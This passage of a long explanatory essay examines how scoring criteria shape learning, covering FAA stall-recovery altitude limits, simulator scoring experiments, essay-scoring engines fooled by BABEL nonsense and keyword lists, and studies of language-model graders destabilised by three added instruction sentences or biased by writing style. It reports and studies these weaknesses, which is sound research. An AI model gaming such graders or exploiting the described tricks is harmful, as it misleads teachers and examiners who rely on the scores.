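The test used altitude lost as a proxy for the skill of promptly reducing the angle of attack. Under the fixed limit, pilots lost marks for the correct action, which is worse than a blind spot, where they would have earned nothing for it. The form of the test changed what the programmes taught, an effect known as washback. The pilots were not gaming the test, since they flew the recovery that their instructors taught and their examiners wanted.

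### How the FAA removed the number

In its 2010 alert, the FAA kept the phrase "minimal loss of altitude" but corrected how it was interpreted. It encouraged airlines and training centres to stop using predetermined values, and pointed out that an aircraft would probably lose some altitude when the pilot lowered the angle of attack.

Two years later, the FAA's advisory circular *Stall and Stick Pusher Training* (2012) advised examiners to stop basing their evaluation on altitude loss and to look instead at whether the pilot recognised the stall promptly, applied the recovery procedure correctly and stayed within the aircraft's limits. The circular also dropped recovery profiles that combined little or no altitude loss with an immediate move to maximum thrust. It warned training providers that some pilots might need to unlearn what they had been taught.

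The 2015 circular, AC 120-109A, which the FAA amended in January 2017, kept those three criteria and set out the recovery in six steps, with a reason for each:

1. Disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle.
2. Push the nose down until the stall warning stops.
3. Level the wings.
4. Adjust thrust as needed.
5. Retract the speed brakes.
6. Return to the desired flight path.

Airbus, Boeing and three other manufacturers contributed to the list. Its fourth item is thrust, and the pilot should use as much as the situation requires, which may be less than the maximum.

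Much of the circular is meant to undo the old habit. In one suggested exercise, the pilot recovers with the engines at idle, so only lowering the nose can work. The lists of common errors include trying to recover without losing altitude and being reluctant to give up height. The FAA also treats a second stall warning during the recovery as a sign that the pilot may have prioritized saving height or handled the controls too aggressively.

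The old test may not be the only source of the habit. Most instructors report that pilots resist the stick pusher the first time they experience it, pulling back on the column even though they learned in ground lessons to let it move. Some of the reluctance to lower the nose probably comes from an instinct that any pilot has near the ground, and a test with a height limit would reinforce that instinct.

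This is good evidence that a numerical criterion distorted teaching, because the regulator found the practice in a survey and changed its guidance. It is much weaker evidence about pilots' skill, because the alert does not give the number of programmes that used a fixed number, and neither the alert nor the circulars compare pilots trained that way with other pilots. The circulars do cite a review of accidents in which pilots reacted wrongly to a stall or a stall warning, but pilots can react wrongly for many reasons.

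The 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, in which the crew lost control on the approach, should not count as evidence of what the altitude criterion did either. Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, cite the official investigation when they write that surprise and startle are commonly suspected of contributing to crews' inappropriate responses, but they don't connect the crash with the criterion. The FAA's alert about fixed altitude limits mentions no accident.

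### Emergencies that pilots can see coming

Even with the number removed, pilots know what is about to happen in the tests they have to pass, called checks, and can prepare for it. In 2015 the FAA recommended surprise as part of stall training but advised against using it in checks. That is fair to the candidate, but a pilot in a real emergency first has to work out what is wrong.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. Eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots flew a realistic simulator, and all of them responded correctly to emergencies that matched the ones they had practised in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently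 struggled or made critical errors.

The routine test could not reveal this difference, because everyone had passed it. Geven's explanation was that predictable drills give pilots no practice at recognising the many forms an emergency can take. That would be narrowing, since recognition is part of the skill and pilots earn no marks for it in a drill with a known start. The experiment does not prove that the drills caused the weakness, because it had no comparison group that had trained differently. Unfamiliar problems are also harder for everyone. Landman and colleagues add that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised.

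Their own experiment, published in 2017, included such a check for stalls. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, learned the FAA's recovery steps in a briefing and then practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls, in a simulator at Soesterberg in the Netherlands. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once knowing it would happen as they crossed a landmark, and once believing that the stall exercises were over and a study of spatial disorientation had begun. In the surprise version, a strong tailwind and an unnoticed change of trim brought the aircraft into the stall while the pilot looked down to rate his motion sickness on a chart. Half the pilots met this version first.

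A computer script scored the recoveries from the simulator's data, using four criteria based on the FAA's steps.

| Criterion | Met when expecting the stall | Met when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed enough, and avoided further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help bring the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

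No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when prepared, and 14 of the 20 met fewer. The deception worked, since surprise ratings on a 0-to-10 scale averaged 8.4 in the surprise condition and 1.4 in the other.

To meet the criterion in the second row, a pilot had to push the nose down without also making a strong roll or rudder input within two seconds, so the row does not mean that 14 pilots pulled the nose up. One pilot pushed the column fully forward and still failed because he was trying to level the wings at the same moment. All 20 pilots recovered safely in both conditions. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the practice session was too short to make the pilots fully proficient, and that thorough training might protect them from the effects of surprise.

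A pass mark based on altitude loss would have done a poor job of distinguishing expected stalls from unexpected ones. The pilots lost about 1,500 feet on average when they expected the stall and 1,700 feet when they did not, and individual results varied by more than that difference. Yet the number of pilots who began the recovery correctly fell from 16 to 6 when the stall was unexpected. The researchers cautioned that altitude loss and similar figures do not necessarily indicate how well a pilot performed.

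### Does varied practice help?

The same researchers tested a possible remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised in a simulator set up as a light twin-propeller aircraft, unlike the jets they flew at work. The researchers assigned them to two groups of ten, mostly at random, but moved three pilots to balance the groups' experience.

Both groups flew 14 short practice runs with an engine or rudder failure, about half an hour in total. The predictable group knew beforehand which failure was coming and how to respond, and repeated each kind of run several times before moving on. The varied group knew only that something would go wrong. They found out which failure it was after their first attempt, then tried again. The kinds of failure alternated, and the timing, wind and affected side changed from run to run.

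Everyone then flew a circuit at an unfamiliar airport with a short runway. The right engine gradually lost power after the start of the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Landing was the hard part because, at low speed, strong thrust from one engine can roll the aircraft further than the controls can correct. The pilot therefore has to reduce power on the good engine or land fast, which neither group had practised.

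| Result in the surprise test | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine at the critical low speed | 56% | 19% |
| Share of the final stage with helpful unequal throttle | 18% | 46% |
| Pilots' rating of their own understanding (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Pilots' rating of their own surprise (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 2.5 |

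All five differences were statistically significant. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three reacted to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse. The groups did not differ significantly in how startled they felt or in how quickly they named the failures during the test. They also performed similarly on two control tasks, one with a faulty airspeed indicator and one that measured basic handling. The pilots in the varied group therefore do not seem to have been better to begin with.

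During practice, the varied group had looked worse because its pilots took longer to identify the rudder failures and, at first, the engine failures. A grader that rewarded quick identification would have favoured the predictable group, but only two of that group's pilots later landed on the runway. Any system that scores practice carries this risk, because the conditions that raise practice scores can be the ones that teach pilots or other learners the least.

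The gap in landings is large, but the groups were small. Three pilots in the varied group had lost roll control during a practice run and may have learned from that experience in particular, though the difference in landings remained significant without them. The surprise test was a good independent measure in one respect, because it set a new problem that required the same knowledge. But it took place shortly after the practice and in the same simulator, so it cannot show how long the benefit would last or whether it would carry over to real flight.

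### A Navy simulator with three scoring rules

In the 1970s the US Navy already had a simulator that could brief a student, score a flight and choose the next exercise without an instructor. The Canyon Research Group's *Development and Evaluation of Trainee Performance Measures* (1976) describes an experiment in which only the scoring rule differed between groups. In the simulator, students had to fly a jet fighter by instruments through level flight, climbs and dives, level turns, and climbing or diving turns.

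The original rule worked on errors in three quantities. For straight and level flight, a pilot with steady errors would get:

score = 5 × heading error + 0.25 × altitude error + 5 × speed error

with errors in degrees, feet and knots. A pilot who was constantly off by 5 degrees, 100 feet and 5 knots scored 25 + 25 + 25 = 75, and a lower score was better. After each exercise, the software moved the student forward or back by up to three places in the syllabus, depending on the score and on which way the student had moved last time.

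The designers had derived the thresholds from Navy standards, assuming that a score of 75 represented a typical deviation for an experienced aviator. After 12 to 14 hours of training on the system, 12 inexperienced pilots averaged 34 in level flight but 94 or more in climbing and diving turns. The original thresholds were therefore too lenient for the easy exercise and too strict for the hard one.

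The researchers used these pilots' data to build two replacements. One kept the old formula but based its thresholds on the 12 pilots' scores. The other was a statistical model that combined several measures of each flight, including how the pilot moved the controls, and weighted them to best separate early from late performance. The McGill researchers later separated novices from surgeons in a similar way, but the Navy model compared the same people before and after practice.

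A system check revealed a loophole in the statistical model. Some measures had negative weights, so a large enough error on one of them could move the total back towards a good score. Exceptionally poor flying, such as turning the wrong way, could then pass as acceptable. The model was only valid for flights like those used to build it. The researchers fixed this before the trial by automatically giving a poor score to any flight with an extreme value on one of these measures. Nobody reported that a student had used the loophole.

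Fifteen civilian pilots of light aircraft took part in the trial, five with each rule. Each pilot kept flying until they passed the last exercise. The table gives the average number of runs they needed.

| Scoring rule | Level flight | Climbs and dives | Level turns | Climbing and diving turns | Whole course | Adjusted for age and first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 30 | 32 | 21 | 98 | 88 |
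| Statistical model | 22 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 57 | 66 |
| Original formula, measured thresholds | 17 | 22 | 16 | 7 | 62 | 63 |

Canyon Research Group reported that the new rules had cut training time by 34 and 40 per cent after adjustment. It calculated those percentages by dividing the saving by the shorter time. The savings are 25 and 29 per cent of the 88 runs that the original rule required, which is still a lot for a change in scoring alone.

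Students graded by the statistical model spent the longest in level flight, then passed the climbs and dives and the level turns fastest. The researchers suggested that the model held students back until they handled the controls like a trained pilot, while the original formula, which ignored the controls, let them advance with poor technique. That is plausible, and if so, scoring more of the skill helped people learn. But the rule with measured thresholds also ignored the controls, and it did about as well as the statistical model.

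The new rules may also have been easier to satisfy. The measured thresholds were looser than the original ones for climbing and diving turns, which came last in the course. They were stricter for the other manoeuvres, but students still got through the climbs and level turns in fewer runs. The groups' final scores did not differ significantly, but with five people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had also dropped the oldest trainee from each group, partly because those trainees' results varied so much.

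All the outcomes were simulator scores. The researchers did not test the pilots in an aircraft or on anything the scoring rules did not cover. The trial shows that changing the scoring rule can alter how fast people meet a machine's criteria, but it does not show whether the change made them better pilots. The researchers recommended further work at a military training site.

### Software that helps an instructor

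A later Navy project used software to support an instructor. In *Performance Assessment to Enhance Training Effectiveness* (2010), Stevens-Adams, Basilico and colleagues trained 22 civilian volunteers as radar operators for the E-2 Hawkeye, a Navy aircraft that tracks ships and other aircraft. They used a simulated radar console and did not fly.

The software learned from examples of good and bad performance that an expert had graded, then compared each trainee's actions with those examples. It marked possible mistakes on a timeline, and the instructor could replay them afterwards. Ten trainees were given reviews with this tool, while the other 12 received spoken feedback from the instructor for the same amount of time.

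After five training sessions, everyone completed two test scenarios without help, and two human graders assessed them on three tasks. The group that had trained with the tool sent fighters to meet approaching aircraft sooner, and labelled neutral aircraft and ships faster and more accurately. On the third task, noticing a gap in the air defences and moving fighters to fill it, the groups did not differ, and very few people in either group succeeded.

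The gains on the first two tasks are uncertain. The test statistics were 2.03, 1.69 and 1.87, all below the 2.09 or so that the usual two-sided test requires with 22 people. Stevens-Adams and colleagues do not report assigning people to the groups at random. The tool also combined automatic marking with a visual replay, so the replay alone might have helped as much.

This study is somewhat stronger than the 1976 trial because people, rather than the software, gave the final marks. However, they graded the same three tasks that the feedback had covered, so the marks could not show whether trainees had neglected other skills. Communication was an obvious skill to check, because it is central to an E-2 officer's job and the software could not recognise speech over the radio. A trainee who labelled aircraft faster by talking less to the crew would have done better on everything the study measured.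 There is no sign that any trainee did this, but the study did not check for it.

Neither Navy study describes a trainee who exploited the software. This is weak evidence that none did, because neither study was designed to detect it and the trainees had little to gain from it. An airline pilot whose licence depended on a machine's score would have a much stronger reason to look for weaknesses in the grading.

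### When the computer and the instructor disagree

A project at Tuskegee University compared computed grades with instructors' grades. In *Development and Assessment of a Novel Training Package For Basic Maneuvering Tasks*, Ali, Khan and colleagues had 33 novices fly a landing approach on a PC-based simulator. The software measured how much their errors in runway alignment, rate of descent and airspeed varied during the approach. Three certified flight instructors graded the same flights.

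The computed measures correlated only weakly with the instructors' grades, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.27. The instructors agreed with each other much better, though far from perfectly, with correlations of roughly 0.7. They were evidently responding to something the software did not capture.

One possible explanation is accuracy. The software used standard deviations, which measure how steady a quantity is. Taken literally, this means that a pilot who flew a perfectly steady line to one side of the runway would lose no marks for alignment, though an instructor would almost certainly notice. Ali and colleagues do not report whether any novice flew this way.

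On seven of the 33 flights, all three instructors agreed on which quantity the pilot had controlled best and which worst. On those flights, a combination of the computed measures correlated strongly with their grades, at about 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers then used the combined measure for all the training and evaluation flights. Seven flights are too few to justify that, particularly because the selection favoured the clearest cases, and a grader most needs checking on flights where experts find it hard to say what went wrong.

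The project also tested automatic feedback on level turns. Novices who saw their actual path drawn over the intended one after each practice flight did best on two later flights, which were harder and had no feedback. This is modest evidence of transfer, but performance was still measured by deviations in bank angle and altitude, which are closely related to what the feedback showed.

### Recent military systems

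More recent systems tend to combine automatic measures with an instructor's ratings. *Behavior-Based Performance Optimization in Emerging Training Environments* (Zlatkin, Koufogazos and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for B-52 pilots learning to refuel in the air. The pilot has to hold the bomber in position behind a tanker while the two aircraft stay connected. The software gives one pass for more than five minutes of total contact and another for no more than three disconnections. An instructor separately rates 13 behaviours, including precise use of the throttle and composure under stress, from 1 to 5.

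One of those 13 behaviours is recognising when to correct the aircraft's position or disconnect. A pilot who is drifting dangerously should break contact, but doing so uses up one of the three permitted disconnections and stops contact time from accumulating. The automatic criterion could therefore discourage a correct decision, much as the altitude limit did. No one has reported this happening, and the instructor's rating is meant to reward pilots who disconnect for good reason. Zlatkin and colleagues warn that the automatic figures do not fully describe a pilot's performance. Their results come from user testing of the software, which can improve a design but cannot show whether pilots refuel better in real aircraft.

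A Dutch project has examined more closely whether its measures are valid. In *Navigating the Skies*, Thijssen, de Marez Oyens and van der Pal describe scores they are developing for pilots of the Chinook, a large military helicopter, from data its simulator already records. One exercise is a landing in swirling sand, where the pilot loses sight of the ground. The software scores how close the helicopter lands to a marked point, how fast it is descending at touchdown, and the angle of its nose.

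In the first results, about 80 per cent of landings fell below expectation for distance. Either these experienced pilots were surprisingly bad at the task or the standard was wrong. Thijssen and colleagues recognise that a score nearly everyone fails does little to separate good pilots from poor ones, but they are reluctant to relax the standard because that could let incompetent pilots pass.

The early figures may also show a trade-off. Between the first and fourth attempts, the average score for distance rose from 0.25 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the score for a gentle touchdown fell from 1.67 to 1.13. Pilots may have concentrated on the marked point and landed harder as a result. But only eight of the 12 first landings had a matching fourth, the scores varied widely, and the distance score dipped on the third attempt, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

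Thijssen and colleagues plan to have pilots assessed by the software alone, by an instructor alone, and by an instructor who can see the software's results. The comparison should show where the software and the instructors disagree. But it will take place in the simulator, and agreement with instructors would not show whether pilots who trained for the scores fly the helicopter better.

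## Student writers and essay-scoring software

Most of the simulator studies tested people on the kind of machine they had trained with. Research on student writing gives better evidence of what learners gained, because it includes a large randomised trial in which human examiners marked the final test. Public debate about essay-scoring software has mostly been about how easily people can fool it instead.

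### How e-rater produces a score

E-rater, the essay-scoring engine of the testing organisation ETS, predicts human marks from a weighted sum of features, which are listed in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). Several count errors in grammar, word usage and mechanics such as spelling. Others measure how sophisticated the vocabulary is, how much the sentences vary, and whether the writer combines words and prepositions in the usual way. Two more stand for the organisation and development of the essay. The 2016 version added a measure of coherence, based on linking phrases and chains of related words.

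Length influences scores even though it is not on the list. People who write well under time pressure tend to write more, and Cahill and colleagues note that scoring models often learn this pattern.

A simplified engine with made-up weights shows how the parts combine:

predicted mark = 3.5 + 0.4 × accuracy + 0.3 × vocabulary + 0.6 × structure

Each feature is measured in standard deviations above the average essay. An essay that is one standard deviation above average for both accuracy and structure, and uses ordinary words, gets 4.5. If the writer replaces those words with ones three standard deviations rarer than average, the mark rises to 5.4, even if the new words make no sense in their sentences.

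None of e-rater's features checks whether a claim is true or whether the evidence supports it. One essay might argue that a lower speed limit saved lives because accidents fell the following year. Another might doubt that claim because accidents fell just as much in neighbouring towns. A teacher would probably think the second writer reasoned better, but if the two essays are equally fluent, e-rater has little basis for scoring them differently. This matters for tasks like the one that asks graduate-school applicants to evaluate the soundness of a short argument.

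### Attempts to fool e-rater

Cahill and colleagues summarise an early ETS experiment, conducted in 2001 by Powers, Burstein and others, in which experts in writing, language technology and related fields wrote essays that they expected e-rater to mark too high or too low. Human experts graded the same essays for comparison. The writers found it easier to get an undeserved high mark than an undeserved low one, and some very simple padding worked at the time. E-rater now flags essays that are off topic or too repetitive.

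These writers knew far more about writing and software than a typical exam candidate, so supporters of automated scoring argued that experts could fool the engines but students could not. Les Perelman's *BABEL Generator* describes how he set out to test that argument with something less intelligent than any student, a program he wrote with three collaborators that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. One sentence from a sample essay reads, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

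Perelman submitted BABEL's essays to ScoreItNow, a practice website where e-rater scored essays for the GRE, an American graduate-school exam. Of the 38 scored essays, sixteen got the top score of 6, eighteen got a 5, and four got a 4. One other essay was over the word limit and got no usable score.

Perelman's table also suggests that length affected the scores. All the essays were nonsense, so their quality hardly varied, but the four that got a 4 were the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, and every essay that got a 6 had at least 896 words. The essays also differed in wording, so this was not a controlled test of length.

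No human marked these practice essays. On the real GRE, e-rater gives one of each essay's two scores and a human gives the other. If the two scores are far apart, ETS sends the essay to further human raters and usually discards the machine score. So a candidate who produced a BABEL essay in the exam would probably get a low mark.

### ETS's detector and Perelman's reply

Cahill and colleagues at ETS then tested BABEL on a much larger scale, generating 106,239 essays for five writing tasks and running them through e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version lowered many of these scores to a 3 on three of the tasks, but scores on the other two changed little or not at all.

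The researchers found that BABEL's vocabulary was so unusual that its values on the vocabulary feature did not overlap with those of real essays. E-rater had no check for this. It added up the feature values, most of which resembled those of good writing. The researchers used the same features to train a second model to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held back for testing.

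They also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams to see whether it would wrongly flag honest candidates. It flagged 90, according to the detailed results. The paper's abstract gives 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks. Human raters had already given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general method, which measures how closely an essay's words are related in meaning. Real essays were more cohesive on average than BABEL's in all five tasks, but on the task that asked candidates to compare two sources, many real essays scored as low as BABEL's. Even where it works well, such a measure can only detect words that do not belong together, so it cannot distinguish a sound argument from a weak one on the same topic.

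Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no student could use BABEL in an exam. ETS agrees that students are unlikely to write such text. Perelman's concern is that the engine rewards BABEL's surface features, which a student can add to an ordinary weak essay. He writes that test-preparation companies know the engine's flaws and teach students to exploit them, which produces better test takers rather than better writers. ETS's researchers regard BABEL as one of many strategies that developers can find and block, but they also call for scoring features that capture more of what makes writing good.

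An earlier experiment tested a milder tactic that a student might manage. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014, also summarised by Cahill and colleagues) used a computer to replace up to 5 per cent of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores did not change. This suggests that a few fancy words do little for most candidates, but the experiment tested only one tactic, and coaching could combine several.

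Neither side has better evidence about real candidates than the 90 flagged essays. These suggest that hardly anyone hands in BABEL-like text, but a detector trained on complete nonsense would probably miss a sensible essay with some padding. Neither side compared the writing of students who had practised for e-rater with that of students who had not. Outsiders would find it hard to settle the question. Perelman says ETS would give him access to e-rater only if it could review his publications first, and Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside ETS could reproduce their exact results.

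### A trial in 178 Brazilian schools

The best evidence about learners comes from Brazil. In *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020) studied about 19,000 students in their last year at public schools in the state of Espírito Santo. The students were preparing for the ENEM, the national exam that largely determines who gets into university. The exam includes a handwritten essay on a social problem, which must end by proposing a policy to address it.

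The researchers randomly assigned schools to three groups. In 55 schools, students wrote up to five practice essays on an online platform and immediately received a predicted score and comments from the software. In another 55, the software immediately gave a rough indication of quality and feedback on features such as spelling, and a hired human grader supplied the final mark and comments about three days later. The other 68 schools carried on as usual.

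Two people mark each ENEM essay, and a third marks it if they disagree by too much. The researchers combined these official marks with marks for a second essay in the same format, which a testing firm set and graded. The table shows each group's gain over students in the ordinary schools, in standard deviations.

| Part of the mark | Software alone | Software and human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay | 0.095 | 0.095 |
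| Correct language and links between parts of the text | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Understanding of the topic and quality of argument | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Policy proposal | 0.143 | 0.161 |

A gain of 0.095 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain is small, but it appeared in human examiners' marks on new essays that students wrote without the software's help. If students had learned only how to raise the software's scores, the examiners' marks should not have risen. Adding human graders to the software made no detectable difference to the results.

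The last practice topic, art and social change, happened to resemble the 2019 exam topic, access to cinema. The similarity could have given students who used the platform an advantage. But the results were about the same for the second essay alone, which was on Brazilian Portuguese and national identity.

Students in the trial also wrote a story about a special moment in their lives, which people marked as well. Neither version of the programme had a significant effect on the story or on results in other subjects. Ferman and colleagues had considered whether practising for the exam essay might harm other kinds of writing, and their data rule out even a small harmful effect. The students therefore seem to have improved at the exam essay without getting worse at anything the researchers measured, but there is no sign that they became better writers in general.

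The largest gain was in the policy proposal, which Ferman and colleagues consider the most sophisticated part of the essay. The software also gave very concrete feedback on this part. Its report to the student included the number of words and spelling mistakes, along with markers of a proposed intervention and of the people or bodies who would carry it out. Some students may have learned to think harder about policy, while others may have learned to include every element that the examiners look for. It is impossible to tell these apart from the marks. The human examiners did not rely on the software's proxies, but they used the same criteria that the programme was designed to teach.

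The trial cannot separate the effect of being scored from the effect of writing more. Students in the ordinary schools wrote an average of 4.9 practice essays during the year. Those with the software alone wrote 1.6 more, and those with human graders as well wrote 1.4 more. Both groups also discussed about 35 per cent more of their graded essays individually with a teacher. Ferman and colleagues think teachers probably made up for what the software could not do. In an ETS research note, Deane similarly argues that automated feedback can help teachers set more writing and concentrate on more substantive skills.

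According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, the state used the findings to justify buying the version without human graders, which could now reach nearly 30,000 students a year.

### Studies that use the software's own marks

Before the Brazilian trial, at least two randomised studies of writing software had used the software's own scores as their main results. Ferman and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead if students who practised with the software have become better at gaming it.

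Much of the American classroom research concerns PEG Writing, a descendant of the 1966 Project Essay Grade. According to the University of Delaware's *Wilson and Beard study use of writing software in elementary classrooms* (2019), the software evaluates more than 500 characteristics of a text and rates six qualities from 1 to 5: ideas, organisation, style, sentence structure, word choice and conventions.

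Joshua Wilson, an education researcher at the University of Delaware, has run several of these studies. In *Automated Writing Evaluation and Feedback* (2019), Wilson and Rod Roscoe compared 56 sixth-graders who used PEG Writing with 58 who used Google Docs. They assigned whole classrooms at random and included results from a state English test, which is more independent of the software than a PEG score. But Ferman and colleagues point out that only three teachers took part. With so few, differences in teaching could easily hide an effect of the software or be mistaken for one.

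A later study, *Investigating the promise of automated writing evaluation for supporting formative writing assessment* (Wilson, Myers and Potter, 2022), followed 570 pupils in grades three to five from autumn to spring and found little growth. Third-graders improved in all the genres tested and fourth-graders improved in stories, but most other results did not rise. If pupils had found easy ways to exploit the grader, any machine scores would probably have risen more widely. But comparing autumn with spring cannot show how the pupils would have done without the software.

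### What the combined studies show

*Automated feedback and writing* (Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer, 2023) combined 20 studies with 2,828 learners. The studies compared students who received automated feedback with students who received none, a simpler version, or feedback from a teacher or classmate. The average advantage of automated feedback was 0.55 standard deviations, nearly six times the effect in Brazil.

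The effects behind that average vary widely. The researchers estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −1.02 to 2.12, so feedback could do considerable harm in some settings and much good in others. They included only studies from scholarly journals. Their statistical check found no sign that weak results had gone unpublished, but they called for a more thorough check.

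| Type of result | Average effect | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| New writing task | 0.65 | Yes |
| Revision of the same text | 0.27 | No |
| Test straight after the training | 0.57 | Yes |
| Later follow-up test | 0.27 | No |
| Quality of language | 0.61 | Yes |
| Quality of content | 0.57 | Yes |

The average improvement was larger on new tasks than on revisions of the same text, where merely accepting the software's corrections should help most. This suggests that students learned something they could use again. Improvements in language and content were also similar, so these results don't support the idea that only grammar and spelling improve. However, none of the differences between types of result was statistically significant, and the weak follow-up result leaves it unclear how long any improvement lasts.

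Fleckenstein and colleagues did not separate marks given by people from marks given by software, which is a more serious problem for the present question. An effect of 0.65 on a new task would be good evidence of skill if human readers had given all the marks. But if the software that coached the students also scored the new task, they could have raised their marks by again writing to its proxies for quality. The average does not show how much this happened.

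Several newer trials focus on revisions. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports on 354 students in a large undergraduate course who wrote essays applying economic concepts. Human markers gave all the feedback, but for some students the markers could use suggestions from an AI system. Those students revised their essays better. Better revisions are useful in a course, but a student can follow good advice on one essay and still make the same mistakes in the next. The Brazilian design, in which students write a new essay by hand and human examiners grade it, is a better test of what students can do alone.

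### Keyword lists in online courses

The reports about Edgenuity, the learning platform that gave full marks to a boy's keyword lists in 2020, describe real students exploiting a grader. Several of these reports are not independent, because they summarise one investigation by Monica Chin of The Verge. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* and Privacy International both credit her article.

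Chin's report also included students other than the boy. Techdirt recounts that one said they had used keywords throughout the previous semester and received full credit "pretty much every time". Another said they had used keywords only when "completely clueless", and that this worked more often than not. These are a few students' own recollections, so they show that some students used the tactic and that it could work, but not how common it was.

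Edgenuity gave full marks for a single keyword only on some questions. On others, the percentage depended on the number of keywords, according to Edgenuity's website as quoted by a commenter on Techdirt. This may explain the boy's first mark of 50. Edgenuity said in its defence that the algorithm should not "supplant" a teacher's own grading, according to the education blog Curmudgucation (2020). Teachers could have caught the keyword lists by reading the answers, but the students in these reports said they usually received the marks anyway.

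The two students probably lost different things. The student who used keywords all semester missed regular practice in explaining ideas in sentences. The one who used them only when stuck may have learned normally from the other questions, but his full marks hid the topics he needed help with. Both losses are reasonable guesses, since nobody tested what these students knew.

### Language models as graders

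Language models capture far more of a text's meaning than keyword rules or lists of features do, and the best can now match or beat human markers on some exams. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used 570 students' answers to a practical computer-vision exam, each marked by two people. The two markers' totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, while the best model, from Google's Gemini family, differed from the markers' average by 1.64 points.

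That comparison favours the model somewhat, because averaging two markers cancels out part of their error. But the model also did better than a human marker in a fairer test that treated it as a third marker. The questions were programming questions with a reference solution and a detailed rubric. The model may be less accurate on argumentative essays, which have no single solution to compare them with.

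*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), which combined 890 results from earlier studies, found much weaker performance on children's short answers. The questions that were easiest for people to mark were sometimes the hardest for language models, and chatbot-type models agreed with human markers substantially less than an older design that processes the whole answer at once. The best results Hardy cites for chatbot models without extra training come from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are now well behind the leading models. The study is therefore better evidence about software that schools have already used than about what is possible now.

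A small change in a teacher's instructions can also disrupt a grader. Habibullah and colleagues added three sentences telling the model to be harsh, to award the lowest defensible mark for faulty work, and to give no partial credit for a task that did not run. Of 17 open-weight models, 14 became seriously inaccurate on the computer-vision exam, and three of those gave almost every student zero. The leading commercial models became stricter but still graded sensibly.

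On a second exam with 1,038 students, the same instructions made ten of the 17 open models worse and seven better. The improvement came mostly from models that had been too generous. Further training on about 3,900 human-marked answers made five smaller open models much more stable.

None of these students practised against the models, so any account of what they would learn from such graders is a prediction. A grader that awards no partial credit would give students little reason to attempt a difficult task they might not finish. One that is too generous would encourage them to stop revising early. If a school changed the grader's instructions between assignments, students might attribute a higher mark to something they had done and learn a false rule about the grader.

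Bias towards a particular writing style could have a more lasting effect. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 of them essay questions. They then made three versions of each answer with the same content: one with grammar mistakes, one in informal language, and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two open models to grade only the content and ignore the style. The table shows how many points out of ten the altered essays lost on average.

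| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The models rarely penalised the same changes in mathematics and programming answers, where they could compare the work with a definite result. Both models are fairly old, and the researchers wrote all the answers themselves. They also assigned human marks to each question rather than to each altered version, so the study cannot show whether teachers given the same instructions would have been better at ignoring style.

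If a school used such a grader for history essays, students who practised with it would learn that changing the tone can raise a mark by one or two points without improving the argument. Students who speak English as a second language would have the strongest reason to work on phrasing. Some of that work would be worthwhile, since formal English is useful and is part of the skill in a writing course. In a history course, working on phrasing would be narrowing if it took time from evidence and argument, and having other software polish the sentences would be gaming.

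Hardy also gives an example of possible racial bias. ChatGPT graded the same third-grade essay twice, with only one word in the instructions changed, from "white" to "black", to describe the pupil. It gave the "white" pupil 1 out of 2 and the "black" pupil 0. One pair of scores cannot show whether this was bias or ordinary variation in the chatbot's output, though Hardy notes that other studies have found similar patterns. If the bias is real, a pupil cannot overcome it by writing better, and practising against the grader would teach only that effort affects the mark less than it should.

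## An English test whose candidates memorised templates

The Pearson Test of English Academic, or PTE, shows how a large group of candidates adapts to an AI grader over many years. Pearson launched the test in 2009, and software has done most of the marking since. Candidates speak into a microphone and type at a computer for about two hours. They receive scores from 10 to 90 for listening, reading, speaking and writing, and an overall score. Pearson (2025) reports that more than 3,500 institutions trust the test, and Pearson's *Australian visas* states that the Australian government accepts it for every visa category.

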